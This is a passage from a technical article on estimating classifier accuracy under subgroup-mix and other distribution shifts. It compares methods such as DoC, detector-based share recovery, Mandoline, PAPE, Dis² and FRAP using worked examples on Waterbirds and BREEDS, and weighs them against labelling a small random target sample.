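| Images | Predicted loss of accuracy | True loss | Share reported | Error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 17.6 | 30.3 | 58% | +12.7 |
| Living-17 | 15.2 | 32.4 | 47% | +17.2 |
| Nonliving-26 | 27.1 | 38.6 | 70% | +11.5 |
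| iNaturalist | 5.8 | 12.6 | 46% | +6.8 |

The regression reduces DoC's error in every row because corruption also lowers accuracy more than it lowers confidence, and the fitted rate corrects for that. It doesn't correct for the additional overconfidence on unseen subtypes.

The calculation assumes that accuracy falls in proportion to confidence under corruption. Su and colleagues report averages at only one level of accuracy loss for each dataset, which can't test this assumption. If accuracy falls faster over the first few points of lost confidence than over later ones, the predictor would capture more of the true loss. But to predict the full loss on Living-17, accuracy would have to fall by all 32.4 points over the first 8.9 points of confidence lost to corruption, and not at all over the next 10.1. That is unlikely, so the predictor should still underestimate the loss somewhat. The iNaturalist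 row is the least certain because only three kinds of corruption could be matched there.

Pretraining could make the transfer much better. With the pretrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet-25, confidence fell 0.52 points for each point of accuracy lost on unseen subtypes, and 0.56 points for each point lost under corruption. A predictor using the corruption rate would predict about 93% (0.52/0.56) of the true loss on unseen subtypes. This figure is rough, since the same calculation for the network trained from scratch gives 49% instead of 58%, but the improvement is large either way.

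Training the predictor on unseen subtypes from another dataset would at least use the right kind of shift, but the accuracy lost per point of lost confidence still varies with the dataset and the classifier. ResNet-50 lost 2.4 points of accuracy for each point of confidence it lost on the unseen subtypes of Nonliving-26, and 3.6 on those of Living-17. Applying the Nonliving-26 rate to Living-17 would predict a loss of 21 points of accuracy instead of 32. On Nonliving-26, the vision transformer's rate was 3.9, compared with 2.4 for ResNet-50.

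### Training on simulated mixes

If the source data have subgroup labels, developers can simulate mix shifts by resampling. They might draw one dataset with 80% from subgroup A and 20% from B, and another with half from each. With two subgroups, a regression on mean confidence across these datasets can in theory predict accuracy perfectly. Accuracy and mean confidence are both averages weighted by the same subgroup shares, so they move along a straight line as the mix changes.

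In the earlier two-subgroup example, accuracy is 95% on A and 50% on B, and mean confidence is 91% on A and 86% on B. Going from A to B lowers accuracy by 45 points and confidence by 5, so the regression line has a slope of 9. When the source mix of 90% A and 10% B is reversed, confidence falls by 4 points. The regression multiplies this by 9 to predict a 36-point loss, which gives an estimated accuracy of 54.5%, the true value. AC and DoC both gave 86.5%.

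The same line would be badly wrong for other shifts. Suppose a slight blur also lowers confidence by 4 points, but accuracy falls by only 1.6 points for each point of confidence lost, a typical rate for corruption in the figures above.

| Cause of the 4-point drop in confidence | True loss of accuracy | Line trained on corruption | Line trained on mixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed mix | 36 | 6.4 | 36 |
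| Slight blur | 6.4 | 6.4 | 36 |

One line trained on both kinds of shift would still be off by at least 14.8 points in one of the two cases. The regression needs another statistic that distinguishes the two kinds of shift, such as a measure of image sharpness.

A steep line also magnifies sampling noise. In the example with two confidence levels, 96% and 76%, mean confidence over 500 target predictions has a standard error of about 0.45 points. Multiplying by the slope gives a standard error of 4 points in the accuracy estimate. Labelling those 500 examples would give a standard error of about 2.2 points. If the two subgroups had the same mean confidence, the slope would be infinite, and mean confidence would contain no information about the mix.

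With three or more subgroups, a single statistic is usually not enough. Suppose a third subgroup, C, has the same mean confidence as B, 86%, but an accuracy of 80%. The regression would give the same estimate for a target made up only of B as for one made up only of C, although their accuracies differ by 30 points, so it must be off by at least 15 points on one of them.

More generally, if the statistics are averages over the inputs and the regression is linear, the regression is right on every mix exactly when it is right on each subgroup alone, which is the zero-bias condition again. With m subgroups, meeting this condition generally requires m − 1 statistics that vary independently across the subgroups. A ten-bin histogram provides up to nine, because its shares must add up to 1.

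But even a detailed histogram can't separate subgroups on which the classifier gives the same outputs. The background-only classifier for Waterbirds gives the same outputs for landbirds on land and waterbirds on land, although it is always right on the landbirds and always wrong on the waterbirds. Any regression on its outputs must therefore misestimate accuracy by at least 50 points on one of these subgroups, even if both are in the training mixes. Statistics from another network that recognises the bird could distinguish the two subgroups.

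The Fréchet distance has a different problem, because it measures the size of a shift but not its direction. In the two-subgroup example, B could shrink from 10% of the data to zero or grow to 20%. Accuracy would rise by 4.5 points in the first case and fall by 4.5 in the second, but the average features would move equally far from the source, so only the covariance part of the distance could differ. The average features themselves show the direction, so Deng and Zheng's neural network could in principle learn to tell the two cases apart if its training data included such mixes.

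The simulated mixes must also vary the proportions of the subgroups that will change in the target. Pasting all the birds onto the same new background, as in Deng and Zheng's procedure, would test how the classifier does without its usual background cue, but not what happens when waterbirds become more common on land backgrounds. Resampling waterbirds on land would test this, but only if nothing changes within that subgroup.

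Simulating more mixes can't make up for a small subgroup either. Drawing thousands of mixes from the same 56 held-out pictures of waterbirds on land repeats their sampling error in every mix, so the regression fits that error along with the real pattern.

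## What works when the subgroups can be identified?

If developers know the subgroup of each labelled source example, they need only the subgroups' shares of the target, not the classifier's confidence, to calculate target accuracy under a mix shift. This works because a mix shift is a strong assumption, and some such assumption is unavoidable.

### Why every estimator needs an assumption

Garg and colleagues proved that we can determine an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy only if the data and the assumed type of shift allow only one P(y | x) on the target.

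To prove this, suppose there are two classes, 0 and 1, and two different versions of P(y | x) both fit everything known. A classifier could predict 0 wherever the first version gives class 1 a higher probability than the second does, and 1 wherever it gives a lower one. This classifier makes more mistakes if the first version is true. The available data are the same either way, so no estimator can be right in both cases. Conversely, if only one version fits, anyone can use it to calculate the accuracy. The result concerns arbitrary classifiers, and a particular classifier may be equally accurate under both versions.

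Garg and colleagues illustrate this with a single measurement x that follows a bell curve in each class. Suppose x averages −1 in healthy patients and 1 in ill ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both, and 10% of source patients are ill. The best classifier for this source predicts illness when x is above 1.10 and is 93.0% accurate there. In the target, the measurements follow an equal mix of the two bell curves.

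| Assumption | What stays fixed | Target patients who are ill | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The chance of illness at each x | about 26% | 86.3% |
| Label shift | The distribution of x within each class | 50% | 72.1% |

A patient with x = 0.5 has a 23% chance of being ill under covariate shift and a 73% chance under label shift. The classifier calls that patient healthy in both cases. More target measurements can't show which accuracy estimate is right, because both assumptions predict the same measurements.

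For most classifiers, the two assumptions give different errors, so an estimator that is right under one is wrong under the other. The errors are equal if the source classes are equally common and the cut-off is halfway between the two averages. Garg and colleagues' claim that the errors differ for every classifier is therefore slightly too strong.

### Recovering the subgroups' shares

A mix shift is a label shift with the subgroup in place of the class. The distribution of inputs within each subgroup, P(x | g), stays fixed, so the target inputs follow

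P(x) on target = t₁P(x | g = 1) + … + tₘP(x | g = m)

Only the shares t₁, …, tₘ are unknown. They have a unique solution if the subgroups' input distributions are linearly independent, meaning that no subgroup's distribution is a weighted combination of the others, even with negative weights. Garg and colleagues cite a theorem that a maximum-likelihood method recovers class shares under this condition, and the same argument applies to subgroups. Once the shares are known, the labelled source data determine P(y | x) on the target too, so the impossibility result no longer applies.

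Two subgroups are linearly independent as long as their inputs differ in some way, but three can fail to be even if all of them look different. For example, if subgroup C's inputs were an even blend of A's and B's, a target made up only of C would look the same as one that is half A and half B. The estimate of overall accuracy can then be wrong, unless C's accuracy is also halfway between A's and B's.

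In practice, developers can find the shares with a detector, a second classifier that predicts the subgroup from the input:

1. Train the detector on source data with subgroup labels.
2. On held-out source data, measure how often it flags members of each subgroup, and measure the original classifier's accuracy on each subgroup.
3. Run the detector on the target and record the share of inputs it flags.
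4. Find the subgroup shares that would produce that share of flags.
5. Average the subgroup accuracies, weighted by those shares.

In the two-subgroup example used throughout, accuracy is 95% on A and 50% on B, and the target is 10% A and 90% B. Suppose a detector flags 90% of B and 20% of A, and that it flags 83% of the target. If b is B's share of the target, then

0.9b + 0.2(1 − b) = 0.83

so b = 0.63 / 0.7 = 0.9. The estimated accuracy is 0.1 × 95 + 0.9 × 50 = 54.5%, which is correct. AC and DoC both gave 86.5%.

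The detector makes many mistakes, but the calculation corrects for them. On the source, the detector flags 27% of the examples although B is only 10% of them, and two thirds of its flags are wrong. On the target, about 98% of its flags are right. The calculation uses only the rates at which the detector flags each subgroup, and those rates are the same on the source and the target.

With more subgroups, the detector needs more outputs, and each output gives one equation:

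target share with output j = sum over g of P(output j | g) × t_g

The probabilities P(output j | g) form a matrix, and solving the equations means inverting it. For Waterbirds, the detector could have four outputs, one for each pairing of bird and background. The maximum-likelihood method uses the detector's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no flags. It chooses the shares that make the target inputs most likely, that is, those that maximise the average over target inputs of

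log(sum over g of (t_g / s_g) × P(g | x))

where s_g is the source share of subgroup g and P(g | x) is the detector's probability, which has to be calibrated on the source. This method uses more of the information in each input. If the detector gives only flags, both methods give the same answer in the example.

### How many labelled examples it takes

These calculations assume the accuracies and detection rates are known exactly, but developers have to measure them. Suppose the held-out source data has 450 examples from A and 50 from B. B's measured accuracy then has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or 7.1 points. Since B is 90% of the target, this alone gives the final estimate a standard error of about 6.4 points.

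The detection rate on B is estimated from the same 50 examples, which contributes another 2.5 points of standard error in accuracy. The share of inputs flagged in a target of 500 contributes 1.1 points. If these errors are independent, the total standard error is about 6.9 points.

That is far better than an estimate that is 32 points too high, but it is imprecise for 500 labels. Labelling 50 random target inputs would give a standard error of 7.0 points, without any assumption about the shift. The source labels help so little because most of them are for examples of A, which is now rare. Reducing the standard error from 6.4 points to 2 would take about 500 examples of B, or 5,000 randomly drawn source examples.

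The detector also has to separate the subgroups well. If it flags both at nearly the same rate, its matrix is nearly singular, and small errors in the rates become large errors in the shares. The table shows the standard error of the accuracy estimate, in points, for three detectors with the same sample sizes as before.

| Flags on B / on A | From the share of flags in the target | From the detection rate on B | Total, including B's accuracy |
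|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 20% | 1.1 | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| 70% / 40% | 3.2 | 8.7 | 11.3 |
| 52% / 48% | 25 | 72 | 76 |

The last detector is useless with these samples, although in theory the shares still have a unique solution. More unlabelled target data would reduce only the first source of error. Reducing the other two takes more labelled examples of B.

### Subgroups missing from the list

The calculation assigns every target input to one of the listed subgroups, including any that belong to none of them. Suppose the target consists entirely of a new subgroup, C, and the detector flags 55% of it. The equation then gives B a share of 50%, and the estimated accuracy is 72.5%. The true accuracy on C could be anything, for the reasons given in the section on novel subgroups.

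The detector's output sometimes shows that something other than the mix has changed. Apart from sampling error, no mix of A and B can produce fewer than 20% flags or more than 90%. A target with 97% flags would give B an impossible share of 110%. A detector with more outputs allows a stricter check. Suppose it can answer "probably A", "unsure" or "probably B", and is unsure about 20% of A and 20% of B. Every mix then has 20% unsure outputs, so a target with 40% can't be a mix of A and B. But a target that passes the check may still contain a new subgroup, if the detector's outputs on that subgroup happen to resemble those on a mix of the old ones.

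### Reweighting by user-written slices

Reweighting the source examples, a form of importance weighting, gives the same weighted average. In the two-subgroup example, each source example from B gets a weight of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 and each one from A gets 0.1 / 0.9 = 1/9. The weighted accuracy on the source is then 54.5%.

*Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) presents a version for developers who have an idea of what has changed but lack exact subgroup labels. Users write slicing functions, each of which gives a yes-or-no answer about an input, such as whether a comment contains the word "men". Mandoline then chooses weights that make the slices as common in the source as in the target. The logarithm of each weight is a sum of terms for single slices and for pairs of slices that the user says are related, so ten slices don't need a separate weight for each of their 1,024 combinations.

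Weighting by slices ignores changes that have nothing to do with accuracy. Chen and colleagues simulated an irrelevant feature that was present in every target example but very rare in the source. Weights based on all the features relied on the few source examples that had it, and their estimate could be worse than assuming that accuracy hadn't changed. Mandoline, which weights by slices, wasn't given the feature, and its relative error was only 0.01.

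Mandoline was also tested on real data, and the table gives the average error in percentage points. The feature-based weights come from a logistic regression trained to distinguish source examples from target examples.

| Shift | Slices | Assume no change | Feature-based weights | Mandoline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA: blurry photographs rise from 1% to 30% | Blurry or not | 1.74 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
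| CivilComments: identity groups change in frequency | Eight identity labels | 1.62 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| SNLI to MNLI: sentence pairs from one genre to many | Predicted class and entropy | 6.2 | 5.5 | 3.6 |

The CelebA test is a mix shift with known subgroups. A ResNet-50 that classified faces as male or female was right on 97.5% of sharp photographs and 91% of blurry ones. The weighted average for the target is 0.7 × 97.5 + 0.3 × 91 = 95.6%, which matches the accuracy Chen and colleagues measured. But accuracy fell by less than 2 points in this test and changed by only 1.6 points in the CivilComments test. Both tests are much easier than one whose target contains only the worst group.

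On CivilComments, Chen and colleagues also replaced the identity labels with simple keyword searches, which matched the labels with an average F1 score of 0.9. The estimation error was 0.10 points, no higher than with the labels. Noisy slices can increase the error much more when the subgroup mix changes a lot.

### When slices are noisy or incomplete

Suppose someone uses the detector's flag as a slice in the two-subgroup example without correcting for its mistakes. If those mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's, the classifier is right on 80.0% of flagged source examples and 94.4% of the others. In the target, 83% of the inputs are flagged, so the reweighted accuracy is 0.83 × 80.0 + 0.17 × 94.4 = 82.4%. This is 28 points too high because flagged examples are mostly A in the source and almost all B in the target. The earlier calculation, which used the same detector's detection rates,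 gave exactly the right answer.

Mandoline has a correction for noisy slices, but it is hard to use here because the user must supply, for both the source and the target, the probability that an example has the property given the slice's output. In the example, a flagged input has a 33% chance of belonging to B in the source and a 98% chance in the target. Only the first figure can be measured on the source. Using the source figures for both would put B's share of the target at 28% instead of 90%. Starting from the detection rates is safer because a mix shift doesn't change them.

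Slices can also miss a subgroup. Chen and colleagues prove an upper bound on Mandoline's error with three parts. The first measures how much the frequency of any hidden, relevant property changes within the slices. The second depends on mistakes in the noise correction, and the third is sampling error, which grows with the largest weight. More data reduces only the sampling error.

Chen and colleagues' hardest test shows how large the effect of a hidden property can be. It uses HANS, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence uses only words from the first. The second sentence follows from the first in half of the pairs. In SNLI, the source, it follows in all but 1.7% of pairs with this kind of overlap, so a model can learn to treat overlap as a sign that the second sentence follows. The researchers moved 1% of HANS into the source to give it some examples of the rare kind,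 then added slices step by step.

| Slices used | Average error in points |
|---|---|
| Word overlap | 16.9 |
| + rough signs that the second sentence doesn't follow | 11.8 |
| + sentence structure | 6.9 |
| + the model's entropy | 5.9 |
| + predictions of a network trained to tell source from target | 0.6 |

The overlap slice correctly identifies what all the HANS pairs have in common, but it combines two subgroups whose proportions change within it. Chen and colleagues could see the error shrink because they had the target labels, but a user without those labels would see five different estimates and wouldn't know which was best. Most of the improvement also came from the last slice, since weights based on that network's predictions alone gave an error of only 1.2 points. The network could separate the HANS pairs perfectly from the rest of the source, which might not be possible for a less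 distinctive subgroup.

When users don't know what has changed, slices based on the model's entropy are a convenient default. Chen and colleagues used them to estimate how accurate models trained on film reviews were on other texts. The estimates' average error was between 0.2 and 4.7 points on four targets, including a set of tweets on which the models' accuracy fell by up to 23 points.

But with two classes, entropy depends only on confidence, so these slices don't correct subgroup bias. In the example with two confidence levels, 96% and 76%, each level is a slice. Source accuracy in the slices is exactly 96% and 76%, so reweighting the slices to match the target gives 86.5%, the same as average confidence. Slices help with a mix shift only if they separate inputs that have the same confidence but different chances of being right.

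### Recalibrating for the target

Probabilistic adaptive performance estimation (PAPE), which Białek and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, needs neither subgroup labels nor slices. It recalibrates the classifier's confidence for the particular target, on the assumption that the change is a covariate shift:

1. Pool the source and target inputs, and train a separate model to predict which of the two each input came from.
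2. Give each source example a weight of (n_s / n_t) × h / (1 − h). Here h is that model's probability that the example came from the target, and n_s and n_t are the numbers of source and target examples.
3. Use the weighted source examples to fit a new mapping from the classifier's scores to probabilities.
4. Apply the mapping to the target scores and average the resulting probabilities of being correct.

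If a subgroup is obvious from the input, PAPE handles a mix shift well. In the example with two confidence levels, the ideal weights are 9 for B and 1/9 for A. After weighting, 65.5% of the source predictions at the higher level are right, and 42.3% at the lower one. In the target, 52.5% of predictions are at the higher level, so PAPE's estimate is 0.525 × 65.5% + 0.475 × 42.3% = 54.5%, which is the true accuracy. The mapping uses only the confidence, but PAPE fits it to a weighted source with the same mix as the target. Białek and colleagues prove that PAPE's error in estimating accuracy is at most the calibration error that remains on the target.

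They tested PAPE on US census data with five yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting a person's income group or employment. For each state, they trained five kinds of model on 2015 data, fitted the estimators on 2016 data, and estimated performance on blocks of 2,000 people from 2017 and 2018. This gave 959 combinations of dataset and model. They divided each estimate's error by the standard error that sampling alone would produce in the accuracy of a block that size.

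| Estimator | Average error, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| PAPE | 0.97 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 |
| Calibrated confidence, without weights | 1.08 |
| DoC, with a line fitted on resampled data | 1.13 |
| ATC | 1.58 |
| Assume no change | 1.62 |
| COT | 2.10 |

Even a perfect estimate of the underlying accuracy would score about 0.8 here, because each block's measured accuracy is noisy. PAPE comes close to that limit and does slightly better than importance weighting. Importance weighting averages records of whether each source prediction was right, which is noisier when a few examples have large weights, while PAPE uses smoothed probabilities.

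The shifts were mild, though. With 2,000 predictions and an accuracy of 80%, one standard error is about 0.9 points, so assuming no change would have been wrong by only about 1.5 points on average. PAPE's lead grew when performance changed more, but these results provide little evidence about a 36-point fall. Białek and colleagues, three of whom work at the monitoring company NannyML, also say that PAPE works best on data with few input variables. Estimating the weights gets harder as the number of variables grows, and a photograph has far more of them than a table of census records.

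### When the input doesn't reveal the subgroup

PAPE and ordinary importance weighting both require P(y | x) to stay fixed. As the first section showed, a mix shift can break this assumption when subgroups depend on the label. For example, two identical blurred photographs must get the same weight, even if one shows a waterbird and the other a landbird. If waterbirds on land become more common in the target, only the waterbird photograph's weight should rise, but the input gives no way to tell the two apart.

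The noisy detector shows how large the resulting error can be. If the flag captured everything the input reveals about the subgroup, perfect input-based weights would give 82.4%, the same as the uncorrected slice. Solving for the shares gives 54.5% because it assumes that P(x | g) stays fixed, which holds under every mix shift, whether or not the input determines the subgroup. Each source example then gets its weight from its recorded subgroup, which developers know even when the picture is blurred.

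Recording subgroups doesn't help if the detector responds to them in the same way. A detector that responds only to the background flags waterbirds on land and landbirds on land at the same rate, so its matrix is singular. Input-based weights that use only the background also fail. For the background-only classifier on an even mix of the four subgroups, they estimate accuracy at 91.8%, the same as AC, while the true accuracy is 50%. The weights correctly reduce the share of land pictures from 74% to 50%, but landbirds still make up 98.4% of those pictures.

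Input-based weights can be unreliable for other reasons too. In *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems*, Naranjo-Alcazar, Mesaros and colleagues (2026) labelled a few recordings from the new data and used weights to correct for how they had chosen them. Logistic-regression weights worked well when they chose recordings to be as different from each other as possible. The same weights made no correction when they chose the recordings on which the classifier was least confident, and overshot the true accuracy when they chose one typical recording from each cluster. This shows that one weighting method can correct too little or too much depending on how the labelled and unlabelled data differ, although the study didn't test a mix shift between two populations.

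### Calibrating each class separately

Li and colleagues' tool, MOVAL, fits separate confidence parameters for each class on the source and then keeps them fixed, without estimating the target's mix. In the temperature-scaling version, each class gets its own temperature, chosen so that the estimated performance for that class matches its true performance on the source.

Li and colleagues also combine several confidence scores, because the combination was more reliable than any single score. They report that, across six tasks and 6,572 test settings, MOVAL reduced estimation error by 43% in real-world classification and by more than 50% in segmentation (outlining structures such as brain lesions in an image). MOVAL can also estimate sensitivity, precision and other measures for each class. Because they mainly studied changes in image acquisition, the reported error reductions don't measure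 how well it handles a mix shift.

Class-wise calibration should help with a mix shift when the subgroups closely follow the predicted classes. If the classifier in the two-subgroup example predicted one class for everything in A and the other for everything in B, separate corrections for each predicted class could remove both subgroup biases, and the estimate would be right on every mix. If the subgroups are the true classes, they only partly match the predicted classes, as was the case for the separate ATC thresholds in Flühmann and colleagues' X-ray tests.

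Class-wise calibration can't help when subgroups with different accuracies receive the same prediction. The background-only classifier is already calibrated within each predicted class on the source, so there is nothing for it to correct, and the estimate on an even mix stays at 91.8%.

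## What can be concluded when the subgroups are unknown?

Developers need source data with subgroup labels to solve for the subgroups' shares. Without those labels, they can still look for a minimum accuracy, use information from a second model, or measure accuracy directly on a few labelled target examples.

### A lower bound from a second classifier

Many decisions require only a lower bound on accuracy. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, derive such a bound, called Dis². They start by writing target error as source error plus the difference between the two. That difference is the rate at which the classifier disagrees with the true labels on the target, minus the same rate on the source.

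Nobody knows the true labels on the target, so Dis² uses a second classifier, called the critic, in their place. Training pushes the critic to agree with the original classifier on the source and disagree with it on the target. If the critic's gap is at least as large as the true labels' gap, then

target error ≤ source error + disagreement with the critic on the target − disagreement with the critic on the source

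The condition is plausible because the critic is trained to make the gap as large as possible, whereas the true labels don't depend on the classifier. The critic is a linear classifier that takes as input either the original network's internal features or its raw scores. With two classes, it is trained to match the network's predictions on the source inputs and the opposite predictions on the target inputs.

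The bound also needs an allowance for sampling error. With n_S source and n_T target examples, adding

√((n_S + 4n_T) × log(1/δ) / (2 × n_S × n_T))

to the right-hand side makes the bound hold with probability at least 1 − δ, if the condition on the critic is true. For δ = 1%, this adds 15 points with 500 examples of each kind and 5 points with 5,000.

Rosenfeld and Garg tested Dis² on 11 image collections, including the four BREEDS tasks. In the table, coverage is the share of tests in which true accuracy was at least as high as the method's figure. The other columns are in percentage points and combine all 11 collections.

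| Method | Coverage | MAE | Average overestimate, when too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 12% | 10.6 | 11.8 |
| DoC | 17% | 10.5 | 12.2 |
| ATC | 30% | 6.7 | 8.4 |
| COT | 26% | 6.9 | 8.5 |
| Dis², raw scores | 99% | 15.0 | 0.1 |
| Dis², internal features | 100% | 28.1 | none |

Dis² almost never overestimates accuracy, but its estimates are often far too low. The gap is especially large on some BREEDS targets with as few as 68 images, where the allowance for sampling error alone lowers the estimate by at least 18 points.

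Subtracting a safety margin from ATC works almost as well on average. When Rosenfeld and Garg set the margin on other datasets, aiming for 95% coverage, ATC reached 94.4% with an MAE of 15.0. But its failures, though rare, were much worse, overestimating accuracy by 8.8 points on average.

### When the critic misses the subgroup

The condition on the critic can fail. Rosenfeld and Garg predicted this for networks trained to make source and target features look alike, because such training leaves the critic little to tell them apart by. Coverage for these networks fell to 75% with raw scores.

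A mix shift can cause the same problem. In the two-subgroup example, accuracy is 95% on A and 50% on B, and the mix goes from 90% A to 90% B. The table leaves out the sampling allowance.

| What the critic can use | Largest possible gap | Minimum accuracy from Dis² | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subgroup | 80 | 10.5% | 54.5% |
| Only the two confidence levels | 20 | 70.5% | 54.5% |

If the critic can distinguish B from the rest of the data, it disagrees on all of B and nowhere else. The lower bound on accuracy is then valid, as it always is when the critic can distinguish the subgroups that have grown, but it is 44 points below the true accuracy. If the critic's only input is confidence, the best it can do is disagree on the data at the lower confidence level, which grows from 27.5% of the total to 47.5%. The lower bound is then invalid, because it is 16 points above the true accuracy.

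This makes the raw-score version risky on two-class tasks, where the scores contain little besides the confidence. Nearly all the collections in the tests have ten or more classes. Internal features are safer because they may describe the bird even if the network's predictions rely on the background. But if the features describe only the background, the Dis² guarantee would be about 69% accuracy on waterbirds on land, when the true accuracy would be zero.

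Target labels can sometimes confirm afterwards that the condition held. Rosenfeld and Garg could confirm it for 55.7% of targets with at least 500 images when they used internal features, and for 25.7% when they used raw scores. The other cases were inconclusive.

Later work studies how to choose the critic. According to *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025), the usual training losses are not Bayes-consistent, so even unlimited data may not produce the critic with the largest gap. *ODD* (2025) tightens the bound by having the critic agree with the classifier where source and target overlap. That could fail under a mix shift, because every target subgroup also exists in the source. If the method counted B as overlap, the critic would agree with the classifier on B, and the bound would miss the whole 36-point fall.

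### The worst subgroup of a given size

*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) needs no target data. It finds the lowest accuracy the classifier could have on any subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the source.

A simple version uses only the overall error rate e. Even if all the errors fall in one subpopulation that makes up a fraction α of the data, its error rate is at most e/α. The Waterbirds network that Sagawa and colleagues trained has an error rate of 2.7%, so it must be right on at least 73% of any subpopulation that makes up a tenth of the data. The bound guarantees nothing for waterbirds on land, which make up only 1.2% of the data.

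The paper gets a more useful bound by considering only subpopulations defined by chosen attributes, such as age or location. Users don't have to list the groups or their combinations. In principle, they can use labelled source data to predict the error rate for each combination of attributes, sort the source data by predicted error, and average over the fraction α with the highest predicted error.

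This covers a target if no combination of attributes is more than 1/α times as common in the target as in the source, and the classifier's accuracy within each combination stays the same. In the two-subgroup example, B becomes nine times as common, so α is 1/9. If the attributes reveal B, the worst ninth of the source is all of B plus a little of A, and accuracy on it is 54.5%, the same as the target accuracy. If the attributes reveal only the confidence level, the worst ninth comes from the 76% level, so the computed worst case is 76%, which is higher than the target accuracy.

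Users can also start from the accuracy they require and find the smallest α that still guarantees it, which the paper calls a certificate of robustness. In the example, the smallest α that guarantees 80% accuracy is 30%, so B can grow to a third of the data before accuracy drops below 80%. No certificate covers a subgroup absent from the source, because its share there is zero and any multiple of zero is still zero.

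Conformal prediction gives a related guarantee for single predictions. It returns a set of possible labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, prove that a classifier that predicts each input's subgroup can preserve this guarantee when the mix is unknown. Their proof requires subgroup labels on the source data. When those labels are missing, they give more weight to source examples similar to the input, but only experiments support this method.

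### Help from a foundation model

A second model can expose confident mistakes if it doesn't make the same ones. Fused Reference Alignment Prediction (FRAP), which Li and colleagues proposed in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, uses CLIP, a general-purpose model trained on captioned pictures:

1. Run both models on the target images.
2. Choose a temperature for CLIP that brings its probabilities as close as possible to the classifier's.
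3. Blend the two sets of probabilities for each image, giving more weight to the more confident model.
4. Score each image by multiplying the classifier's probability for each class by the blend's, and adding up the results.
5. Set a threshold on labelled source data, as ATC does, and count the target images that score above it.

FRAP's small average lead over COTT doesn't hold in every test. The table compares their MAEs on BREEDS when familiar subtypes appear in corrupted or newly collected images.

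| Task | COTT, familiar | FRAP, familiar | COTT, unseen | FRAP, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 3.1 | 8.3 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| Entity-30 | 2.3 | 6.9 | 5.9 | 5.5 |
| Living-17 | 4.1 | 8.6 | 7.8 | 5.4 |
| Nonliving-26 | 3.7 | 9.3 | 5.8 | 6.7 |

The tests left out Waterbirds, CelebA and CheXpert, where a strong spurious correlation might affect both models.

Suppose the classifier gives a waterbird in a forest a 90% probability of being a landbird. If CLIP also gives "landbird" 90%, so does the blend, and FRAP's score is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A landbird that both models classify correctly with the same confidence also scores 0.82, so FRAP's score doesn't distinguish the error from the correct prediction. If CLIP instead gives "waterbird" 90%, the blend is evenly split and the score drops to 0.5. CLIP may partly share the classifier's shortcut, since many captioned photographs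 of waterbirds presumably show water.

There is a simple limit on how much a reference model can mislead. If someone treats its predictions as the true labels, the accuracy estimate is off by at most the reference's own error rate on the target. With two classes, the exact error is

estimated accuracy − true accuracy = 2b − r

where r is the reference's error rate and b is the share of inputs that both models get wrong. If CLIP is wrong on 20% of waterbirds on land, the estimate is 20 points too high when the classifier makes all the same mistakes and 20 points too low when it makes none of them.

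When Li and colleagues replaced CLIP with random probabilities in the FRAP tests, the average MAE over 18 targets rose only from 6.53 to 8.10 points. They take this as evidence of robustness, but it also means that much of FRAP's performance comes from the classifier's own confidence and the threshold. ATC, which uses only those, averaged about 8.5. The choice of reference model also matters. With SigLIP, which is similar to CLIP, the alignment step raised the error from 5.65 to 7.32 points, and the paper leaves open how to choose a reference.

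### Labelling 100 target examples

A small random sample of labelled target examples gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy under any shift, even when the subgroups are unknown. The standard error is √(a(1 − a)/n), where a is the accuracy and n is the number of labels. With 100 labels, it is 5 percentage points at 50% accuracy, the worst case, and 3 points at 90%. A 95% interval at 50% accuracy therefore extends about 10 points either way.

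To compare this with an estimator's MAE, we need the average size of the error, which is about 0.8 times the standard error. With 100 labels, the average error is at most about 4 points. The table uses Li and colleagues' results for unseen subtypes in Living-17 and shows how many random labels would give the same average error at 50% accuracy.

| Method | MAE | Equivalent number of labels |
|---|---|---|
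| AC | 22.1 | about 3 |
| ATC, entropy score | 9.3 | about 19 |
| COTT | 7.8 | about 27 |
| FRAP | 5.4 | about 55 |
| 100 random labels | 4.0 | 100 |

No method in their comparison had an MAE below 5.3 points on the unseen subtypes of any of the four BREEDS tasks, so 100 labels would have given a more accurate estimate on each. An estimator can be much more useful when its assumptions suit the shift. On familiar subtypes in Entity-30, COTT had an MAE of 2.3 points, which would take about 300 labels to match.

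An accuracy estimate from randomly chosen labeled cases also has a known margin of error, and deciding whether to use the classifier may take even fewer labels. Suppose a hospital requires 80% accuracy and finds that the classifier is right on only 11 of 20 random cases. If its true accuracy were 80%, it would get 11 or fewer right about 1% of the time.

Labeling a random sample of the target gives a much less precise estimate of accuracy for a rare subgroup than for the whole target. If the subgroup makes up a tenth of the target, 100 labeled examples include about ten of its members, and the estimate of its accuracy has a standard error of up to 16 percentage points.

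The strongest guarantees may require some target labels. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies conformal prediction sets that must be reliable for every class. It finds that labelled target examples can certify these sets under an unrestricted shift, but unlabelled inputs can't.

### Reducing the number of labels

Prediction-powered inference uses labels to correct a label-free estimate. Give every target input a score, such as the classifier's confidence, and let "correct" be 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Then

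estimated accuracy = average score on all target inputs + average of (correct − score) on the labelled ones

The second term measures the score's bias on the target and removes it, as long as the labelled inputs are a random sample. With many unlabelled inputs, the estimate's precision depends mainly on how much "correct − score" varies.

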